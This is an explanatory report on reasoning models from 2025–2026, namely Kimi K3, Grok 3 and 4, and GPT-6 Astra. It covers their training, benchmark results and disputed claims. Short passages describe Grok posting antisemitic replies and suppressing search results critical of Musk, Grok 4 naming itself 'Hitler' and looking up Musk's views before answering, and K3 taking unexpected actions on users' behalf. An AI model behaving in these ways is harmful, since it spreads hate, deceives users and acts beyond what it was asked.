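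Moonshot began to train for this in earnest with K2, released in July 2025. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a shift toward "Agentic Intelligence", the ability to perceive, plan, reason and act independently in complex and changing environments. Moonshot presented this as a departure from imitation. A model that acts can discover things no human wrote down, including the consequences of its own mistakes. K2 did not write a long chain of thought before answering. In November 2025 Moonshot combined long reasoning with tool use in K2 Thinking, which reasons between tool calls.

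There are good reasons to count this as a step toward generality. Several definitions of AGI require it. Agents are the third of OpenAI's five levels, and the company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems. Most paid work also involves many connected actions rather than answering single questions.

It is also a harder test of reliability. If a task takes 200 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 13% of such tasks. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 82%. Few real tasks are this strict, because an agent can often find and fix its errors. Success on a long task therefore depends heavily on the checking and backtracking that Moonshot wanted k1.5 to learn. An agent can also use the output of its tools to find errors, which k1.5 had to find unaided.

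The figures in *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post for its latest model, show how much tools can add. On ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is right.

| Test | K3 without tools | K3 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.5% | 56.0% |
| CharXiv (questions about charts) | 84.8% | 91.3% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 94.3% | 97.8% |
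| MMMU-Pro | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| ZeroBench | 23.0% | 41.0% |

The tool in the image tests was the programming language Python, which a model can use to calculate and to crop or enlarge pictures. Other companies' models also benefit from tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13.5 points with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained 10.

How much of the gain counts toward AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means being able to do a job, all of it counts, since people also look things up at work. Hendrycks and colleagues score knowledge and memory as separate abilities, so under their definition a search engine may hide a weakness that remains in the model. Search also makes testing harder, because a model may find a published copy of the question.

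Moonshot's next major model, K2.5, used a system called Agent Swarm, in which a main agent splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents that work at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports results on wide searches, which ask for a long list of items that meet some condition. Agent Swarm raised F1 from 72.8% for a single agent to 79.0%, and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. F1 combines the share of returned items that are right with the share of right items that the system found. Wide search suits this approach unusually well because its parts hardly depend on each other, whereas a proof in which every line relies on the one before is much harder to divide.

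Moonshot said it released K2.5's parameters to speed up progress toward "General Agentic Intelligence". This goal centres on taking action, but it has no stated threshold for judging whether a model has reached it.

### Kimi K3: a much larger model

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its parameters and a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and can take in a million tokens of text at once. It also accepts images.

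Like R1, K3 is a mixture of experts. It has 896 expert networks and selects 16 of them for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot had not disclosed the number of parameters active per token at launch. The technical report gives it as 104 billion, or 3.7% of the total. This is higher than the 50 billion implied by the fraction of experts selected, because some parts of the network process every token.

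K3's ability may come partly from its size, not only from reinforcement learning. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot argues in its report that open models had recently grown in how long they think but not in size, and that K3 was an attempt to make up for that. Moonshot also says that changes to the architecture and training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Nobody outside the company can say how much each source contributed to the improvement.

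The architecture does reflect the demands of long reasoning, however. In a standard network, the memory needed for earlier text grows with every token. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 replaces most of the layers that work this way with a design called Kimi Delta Attention. Each unit of such a layer keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers and updates it as new text arrives, so its memory stays the same size however long the text is. A fixed-size table can't hold every detail of a long text, which may be why Moonshot kept some standard layers.

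Moonshot continued the approach from k1.5, training K3 with RL on general, agentic and programming tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. *Kimi K3: Research Notes* (2026), written by outside readers of the K3 report, describes fine-tuning, then RL to produce nine expert models, then on-policy distillation of the nine into one. DeepSeek used almost the same sequence for V4. For the agentic tasks, the model worked inside small simulated computers (51 million of them, by codepointer's count).

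The technical report also describes what seems to be an extension of partial rollouts. When k1.5 reached its length limit, the software only had to save the unfinished text. An agent that stops halfway through a programming task also leaves files and running programs, and the report lists saving both the unfinished attempt and the state of the simulated computer among its advances. The leading Chinese models of 2026 thus still depend on the methods of January 2025, now applied to much longer and more varied work.

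### How good K3 is

Moonshot conceded that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table gives some of its published results. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, FrontierSWE and SWE Marathon consist of long software projects, and BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. GDPval-AA covers work from many occupations and gives a chess-style rating.

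| Test | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 92.6% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5% | 53.3% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 | 1,600 |

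On GPQA Diamond, where R1 had scored 71.5% eighteen months earlier, the four models now score too close together to rank. K3's clearest weakness is on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scores 10 points below Fable 5. On the occupational tasks, if the ratings follow the usual chess scale, a judge would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 37% of the time and to Opus 4.8's about 60%.

The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness on several tests and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from their developers. Where Moonshot also reports K3's score with a different harness, the difference is small. On DeepSWE, another programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with a neutral one. Fable 5's results may also include answers from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 refuses a request. This could lower Fable 5's scores on some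 tests.

K3 placed about the same in outside tests. It scored 57 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Taboga ranks it third overall on that basis, comparable to Opus 4.8, while codepointer ranks it fourth. The next-best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. Neurohive reports that K3 scored 1,678 points to Fable 5's 1,634 on WebDev Arena, which ranks models by how well they build websites, making K3 the first open model to lead that ranking.

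Taboga notes that K3 wrote about 130 million tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, about twice the median of roughly 63 million. It was also the slowest of the six models he compares, at about half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. Running all the tests still cost less with K3 ($2,437) than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($3,443) or Fable 5 ($5,631), because Moonshot charges less per token.

Besides the scores, Moonshot gives examples of long independent work. In one, K3 took about two hours to reproduce known relations between properties of neutron stars. It checked more than 20 papers against each other, ran the calculation for over 300 models of the stars' matter and found inconsistencies in published formulas. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. In another, K3 spent 48 hours designing a chip to run a tiny language model and testing the chip in simulation. Late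 in K3's development, an early version of the model also did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

These examples cover work far beyond any 2024 test, but Moonshot chose them and doesn't say how often similar attempts failed. Nobody has manufactured the chip. Ethan Mollick, an outside observer quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, had a mixed opinion of K3's related work auditing statistical research, where he found some methodological errors.

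Moonshot AI lists two limitations that come directly from the way it trained K3. First, the model depends on having all its earlier reasoning available. If a harness fails to pass that reasoning back, or a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session, the quality of its work can become highly unstable, which makes sense for a model that uses its own text as working memory. Second, because the training emphasised long and difficult tasks, K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up. Moonshot advises developers to set explicit limits.

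### Did the Chinese laboratories copy?

Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models. Distillation is an ordinary technique, but the dispute is about training on a competitor's answers without permission and how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from doing so.

A company can search its records for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of systematic requests, and it may be able to show that somebody collected its model's answers. To find out what those answers contributed to a finished model, someone would have to train that model again without them.

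Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that distillation alone was not enough to explain K3's performance, according to Big Technology. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so he had little reason to flatter K3, but he was commenting on a newly announced model, not reporting an investigation. Taboga regards the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

Test scores don't settle the matter either. K3 outscores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE Marathon, which a pure imitation would be unlikely to do. But a developer could train a model on a rival's answers, then improve it with RL and get similar scores.

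The case that DeepSeek and Moonshot worked independently is stronger for their January 2025 models. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so neither company could collect it and train on it, and both described in detail how they had used RL to lengthen a model's reasoning. Their work was not fully independent, though, because OpenAI had already announced that large-scale RL worked, and DeepSeek's base model had learned from some text written by OpenAI's models.

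If later models did borrow heavily, their abilities would be just as real to their users. But similar scores from several laboratories would be weaker evidence that each had independently confirmed the method. It would also be harder to predict how Chinese laboratories would fare if American companies managed to cut off access to their models' answers.

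## Grok 3 and Grok 4: reinforcement learning with far more computing power

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on July 9. By then OpenAI had shown that RL on long chains of thought worked, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had explained how to do it. xAI's main contribution was scale. According to Fletcher and Khan, Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips in Memphis, went from concept to operation in 122 days. By May 2025 it had more than 200,000 chips, according to xAI figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2025).

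xAI did not publish a training recipe for either model. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article, lists Grok 3's architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claims that the company trained the model with ten times the computing power of "previous state-of-the-art models". The newsletter makes the weaker claim that pretraining used at least ten times as much as for Grok 2, which was not the leading model of its day.

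The larger pretraining run probably helped. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 3 scored 52.2% on the 2024 AIME by xAI's figures, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 9.3% for GPT-4o. xAI then used RL, mainly on mathematics and programming problems, to train a reasoning version called Grok 3 (Think).

### The Grok 3 chart

xAI announced that Grok 3 (Think) had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. The exam was only a week old, so its questions were unlikely to be in the training data. But the score was cons@64, from a vote among 64 attempts, and xAI's chart placed it beside single-attempt scores for rival models. One of these was o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest setting. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, gives the figures both ways:

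| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

When each model gets one attempt per problem, Grok 3 goes from 7 percentage points ahead of o3-mini-high to 9 points behind, a deficit of about 1.4 problems on a 15-problem exam. It also scores below its smaller version.

An OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out the score o3-mini-high got by voting among several attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "completely wrong" and said xAI had used OpenAI's own method, LatestLY reports. He had a point, since OpenAI's December comparison of o3 with o1 had probably relied on votes too. But OpenAI was comparing two of its own models, whereas xAI gave its model 64 attempts and a competitor's model one. The single-attempt scores suggest that Grok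 3 was close to the best available models at competition mathematics but not ahead of them.

### How much computing power Grok 4 used

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) claims that the company ran RL for the new model "at pretraining scale" on 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the computing power used before. It says new infrastructure and algorithms made the training six times as efficient, and that xAI extended its verifiable training data from mainly mathematics and programming to many more subjects. The announcement does not describe the algorithms or list the subjects.

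A chart in Grok 4's launch video suggested that the model's RL used as much computing power as its pretraining. If so, RL had grown greatly relative to pretraining since R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for R1-Zero at 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining. No outsider has verified the Grok 4 figure, and the chart may have compared chip time rather than the number of calculations. Chips usually perform fewer calculations per hour during RL, because generating long answers one token at a time uses them inefficiently. Pretraining could therefore involve several times more calculations than RL even if both took the same chip time.

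xAI's other claims are hard to reconcile with this one. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Suppose that this brought RL up to the level of pretraining, and that pretraining was the same size for both models. Then Grok 3 used 1 unit for pretraining and 0.1 for RL, and Grok 4 used 1 unit for each, so the total did not quite double.

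At the launch, however, Musk claimed "100 times more training than Grok 2". According to R&D World, he was multiplying a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If the first increase was in pretraining and the second only in RL, the multiplication is wrong and Grok 4's total was closer to 20 times Grok 2's. Another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, claimed that xAI had used ten times as much RL computing power as any rival. Nobody can check that either, because rivals don't publish their figures.

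Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 200,000 of them for 51 days. It puts the cost at $490 million, about 80 times what DeepSeek reported for R1 and its base model together, and the electricity used at 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch warns that these estimates are very uncertain because they rest largely on xAI's often vague public statements.

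### Tools and parallel agents

xAI used RL to train Grok 4 to use tools, including a code interpreter and web search. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports the results that xAI presented at the launch, from its own tests on the 2,500-question exam:

| System | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, no tools | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 with tools | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | 44.4% |
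| Google's Gemini Pro with tools | 26.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 with tools | 24.9% |

xAI also announced that Grok 4 Heavy was the first model to score 50% on the exam. Its score of 50.7% is for the questions that consist only of text, so it should not replace the 44.4% in this table. Without tools, Grok 4 was about level with rivals that had them. Adding tools raised its score by 13 points, and running several copies of the model raised it by another 6.

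Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same problem in parallel, then has them compare their answers. This can work better than a simple vote. If only one agent finds the right answer, a vote would discard it, but in a comparison the other agents may correct their answers after reading its reasoning.

Epoch AI found an arithmetic question about dozens that the ordinary Grok 4 answered correctly in 6 of 10 tries. If four independent agents each had a 60% chance of answering correctly, at least one would be right 97% of the time. Comparing their answers would succeed at most that often, because the agents would also have to pick the right one. On harder questions, they may all make the same mistake.

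Each extra agent costs about as much to run as the first, and comparing the answers adds to the cost. xAI charged $300 a month for access to Heavy and $30 for Grok 4, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. These subscription prices don't show what one answer costs xAI. In the company's demonstration, the wait was about ten minutes.

xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly twice the 8.6% of Claude Opus 4, the previous leader among commercial models. On a set of 120 puzzles, that is about 19 solved instead of 10. Grok 3 mini had scored 0.4% at its low setting. Shortly before the launch, ARC Prize had argued that companies can raise accuracy by using more computing power, and that scores reported without costs are "marketing, not science." xAI's announcement gives no cost for the 15.9%. Even so, the result is better evidence of a gain in ability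 than another high mathematics score, because ARC Prize had designed the puzzles so that the reasoning models of the time would fail them.

xAI also reported a large lead on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694 over five runs, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human participants. This is closer to paid work than an exam is, though the business is simulated and five runs is a small sample.

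### What independent tests found

The most detailed outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI paid for but over which Epoch kept editorial control. On three school competitions with short answers, Grok 4 scored 88% overall, compared with 85% for the previous best models. It was more reliable than earlier models at long calculations, but it rarely found the shortcuts that strong human contestants use. For example, it evaluated a quadruple integral for a problem about random points in a hexagon, which no earlier model in the comparison had solved, while the official solution builds up from triangles and rectangles.

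Epoch called some of xAI's charts misleading because they included AIME scores from runs in which Grok 4 could write programs. The exam's designers intend students to work by hand. In one problem, students must count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A program can solve it by checking all 387 million triples.

Written proofs were much harder for Grok 4. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9% on the 2025 US mathematical olympiad, but xAI marked the solutions itself. The testing group MathArena had its graders mark solutions to the 2025 international olympiad without knowing which model wrote them. Grok 4 scored 12%, or 21% with a prompt that xAI recommended, even though MathArena had it write 32 solutions each time and choose the best. No solution earned more than 3 out of 7 points.

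Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because developers could not easily check and reward written proofs automatically. Two professional mathematicians who tried Grok 4 for Epoch found its proofs inadequate for research. They were much more impressed by its ability to find relevant papers, including obscure ones.

Grok 4 scored 12% and 14% in two runs on FrontierMath's unpublished problems, second only to OpenAI's o4-mini among the models Epoch had tested. It solved six problems that none of the others had solved. Epoch concluded that the additional RL had brought a "clear—but incremental" improvement.

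That judgement is about the whole model, so it doesn't show how much RL contributed. Grok 4 also had new training data and had learned to use tools. To show what effect the extra computing power had, xAI would need to publish results for versions of the same model trained with different amounts of RL.

### How gains from RL scale

Khatri and colleagues ran experiments of that kind on smaller models, using more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as RL continues:

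R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of computing power, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

For example, a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1, would reach 45% at C_mid. Ten times as much computing power would add about 12 points, taking it to 57.3%. Another tenfold increase would add only 2.4 points, taking it to 59.7%.

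But the ceiling can be raised. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, and larger models also had higher ceilings. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. A company that puts ten times as much computing power into a poor training recipe may therefore gain less than one that improves the recipe.

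Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. But they measured success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such forecasts were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing power already used, though reliability varied with the training data and the subject tested. Extrapolating from Grok 4 to a model with ten or a hundred times as much RL would go well beyond that range.

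Pretraining also affects the results of RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models that predicted text better before RL solved more problems after it. The correlation between prediction error and the final success rate was between −0.93 and −0.99, and was strongest with the most RL. If xAI kept pretraining at the same scale for Grok 4, this may have limited what the extra RL could achieve.

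The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that RL is an inefficient way to improve a model once it uses as much computing power as pretraining. He starts from the two graphs OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computing power per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times as much computing power. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much RL has the same effect as letting a model think about three times as long.

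By this rule, the tenfold increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 should have improved performance about as much as letting Grok 3 write answers three times as long. That would be a noticeable but not transformative improvement, which is roughly what Epoch found.

In Ord's argument, the effect of scaling up RL depends on how much computing power it already uses. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit. If RL uses 1% as much, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9%, from 1.01 units to 1.1. If RL uses as much as pretraining, as xAI claimed for Grok 4, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord concluded in October 2025 that companies had nearly exhausted the gains that RL could deliver for little extra computing power, and would have to rely on longer reasoning, which takes more computing power every time someone uses the model.

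Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes parts of this argument. OpenAI's graphs have few points and no numbers on the computing-power axis, so the slopes are uncertain. Better methods can also make RL improve models more for the same computing power. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with the same increase in computing power, though these experiments were much smaller than o1's training. Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, so the high cost of long reasoning may not last.

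SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, is more optimistic about RL. It says that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of progress came from later training, mainly from scaling up RL. But this is compatible with Ord's argument, since he accepts that early increases in RL brought large gains at little cost and questions only whether companies can afford to continue.

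Progress continued after RL reached the level that worried Ord. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from Grok 4's 15.9% in July 2025 to at least 92.5% a year later. Companies have not disclosed how much of that gain came from RL. Ord's slopes may still be roughly right for 2024 methods, but they were a poor basis for predicting that improvement would soon become impractical.

### Antisemitic replies

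Earlier in the week that Grok 4 launched, the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network X posted antisemitic replies to users. Because they came before the launch, the replies are not evidence about Grok 4. xAI later apologised and blamed a software update that had changed the chatbot's instructions, not the underlying model.

In a similar incident in February, Grok had briefly withheld search results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Babuschkin attributed this to an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. In both cases, by xAI's account, a few lines of text altered the behaviour of a model that did very well on tests. A more dependable system would not have followed instructions that led it to post hate speech.

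*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 gave its surname as "Hitler" and searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. Its training in tool use may have contributed. A model that has learned to look up what it doesn't know may also search for its own name and opinions, and that week the search results included many posts about the antisemitic replies. Looking things up had also raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 13 points.

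None of the tests in xAI's announcement would have revealed this. They measure whether a model can reach a correct answer or achieve a set goal, not whether it can judge which sources to trust or what it should refuse to write. xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report and, according to Fletcher and Khan, published one about a month later. They describe xAI as treating safety documents as something to complete after a release.

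### Musk's forecasts and the later Grok models

Musk has made several dated predictions about AGI:

- In March 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029.
- At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, he said he expected Grok to discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026 at the latest.
- In September 2025 he said that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, which he expected to release by the end of that year.
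- In October 2025 he put the chance that Grok 5 would be AGI at 10% and rising.

The first prediction for 2025 failed by any ordinary reading. Grok 4, the leading commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 that summer, solved fewer than one in six of the puzzles, whereas Chollet expected a smart person to solve over 95%. The Grok 5 forecasts are harder to judge, because a 10% chance is compatible with either outcome and Musk did not specify a test for whether the model was AGI. His release date was wrong, though. In September 2026, nine months after that date, xAI's entry on the Artificial Analysis index was Grok 4.7.

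Grok 4.7 scored 46 on that index, and Kimi K3 scored 44 on the same version. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July on an easier version. xAI was thus still competitive, but its early investment in computing power had not given it a lasting lead. SemiAnalysis says that Colossus, at about 300 megawatts, already looked small compared with the gigawatt sites that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were building, and xAI had begun a much larger successor.

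The 2025 models dropped down the rankings quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini*, the June 2025 version of the model ranked 16th of 124 models on Epoch's index of general capability when it was released and now ranks 126th of 240.

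## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that an AGI era has begun

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, almost two years after o1-preview. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Astra is a useful test of whether the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 were early steps toward general intelligence. If they were, OpenAI should have built Astra by the same method, and Astra's gains should extend beyond mathematics and programming, where o1 did best.

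### What OpenAI discloses about the training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one paragraph on how the company trains its reasoning models. Reinforcement learning teaches them to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI had described o1 in nearly the same terms two years earlier. The similarity leaves little doubt that Astra's training developed from o1's, though the paragraph doesn't mention o1.

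OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, total computing power or training problems, or how it divided the work between pretraining and RL. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the training run was OpenAI's largest, with more than 100,000 graphics chips in Texas, and the first in which other models played a significant part in supervision. The chip count is hard to interpret without knowing the type of chip and the length of the run, and xAI had claimed twice as many for Grok 4. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research in pretraining, RL and alignment together. The 2024 method therefore continued, but outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's ability came from it.

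### Brockman's claim

According to Axios, Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" at a briefing for reporters. He said of the arrival of AGI that "it might be about this model", left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a more direct statement from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

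A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to an account in The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The contract was OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, under which a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have had large financial consequences. Brockman's remark had no such consequences, so it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would be willing to defend than a board declaration would have been.

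Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces. He suggested that the AGI era could be dated from a model's ability to operate a computer, one of Astra's main strengths. Gizmodo repeats a remark from Wired in which he predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at about this time. This prediction is about how people will use the term, and nobody can test it yet.

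The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the slogan has a "commercial context", because OpenAI was planning to list its shares, but concedes that Brockman may be right. Siegler joked that the episode had shown only that nobody could agree on a definition.

OpenAI's charter sets a standard for AGI based on economically valuable work, but the launch post doesn't show that Astra meets it. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, but OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's later report on its own laboratory, states that "humans are still central to AI development." OpenAI has strong reasons to automate that work and knows it better than any other kind, so its continued dependence on people counts against the claim that Astra met the charter's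 standard.

Astra also did not lead on every broad test. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, according to OpenAI's own table. Fable 5.1 scored higher, 65.7 to 61.2, on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that OpenAI used. OpenAI nevertheless introduced Astra as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model."

### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

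Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles. Each environment is a small turn-based game that comes with no explanation of its rules or goal. A system has to try actions, observe what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only the same kind of basic knowledge as the grid puzzles.

ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. Its post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that humans can solve all of the games. TechRepublic puts the average human tester's score at 48%, a figure the post doesn't give. Both could be right if at least one person solved each game but few people solved them all efficiently. The test measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds, so a system that finds the solution by trying everything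 scores lower than one that quickly works out the rules.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best model scored below 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for the whole set, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
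|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must choose what to keep in written notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it grows long. The 37-point gap between the best scores therefore mainly measures how much Astra's score drops when it has to rely on its own notes. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

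Reasoning effort also affected results differently in the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max more than tripled Astra's score and lowered the cost. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with the effort set to none. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably comes from keeping the history of the game. ARC Prize does not separate the effect of preserving reasoning from that of keeping the history, and it doesn't explain why Astra did worse at low effort than at none with the Standard harness.

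ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test under those conditions. Astra fell well short of that. But people remember their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter may give a fairer comparison with them. Kimi K3 similarly depends on its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI's launch post lists the 99.9% score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. In kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, the commenter intenex called the comparison "extremely misleading" and quoted an estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the harness used for Astra. Mixing harnesses exaggerates the improvement, much as xAI's chart exaggerated Grok 3's lead. But if the estimate is right, the score still rose by about 70 points with the same harness.

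With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

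Astra's notes suggest that it did this by reducing each game to a shorthand of its own invention, which recorded objects, coordinates, rules and planned moves in a few symbols. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such help.

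Counting actions fits Chollet's definition of intelligence. But that definition also gives less credit for skill gained through practice, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar games, if any, Astra was trained on. Taking fewer actions also doesn't imply using less computation, since the model can compute a great deal between moves.

ARC Prize called the result a "major milestone" but declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The test's games cover a small part of that. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, whereas real work is often open-ended. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

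ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change", and it had used similar language about o3's, a "step-function increase" in capability (Fortune, 2024). The released o3 then did badly on the next version of the puzzles. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of systems that improve themselves, and Astra's score on closed games does not guarantee success on them.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and new theorems

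Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the version Epoch corrected in June 2026, which has 43 problems. OpenAI quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch describing the moment as "end of one era, start of another."

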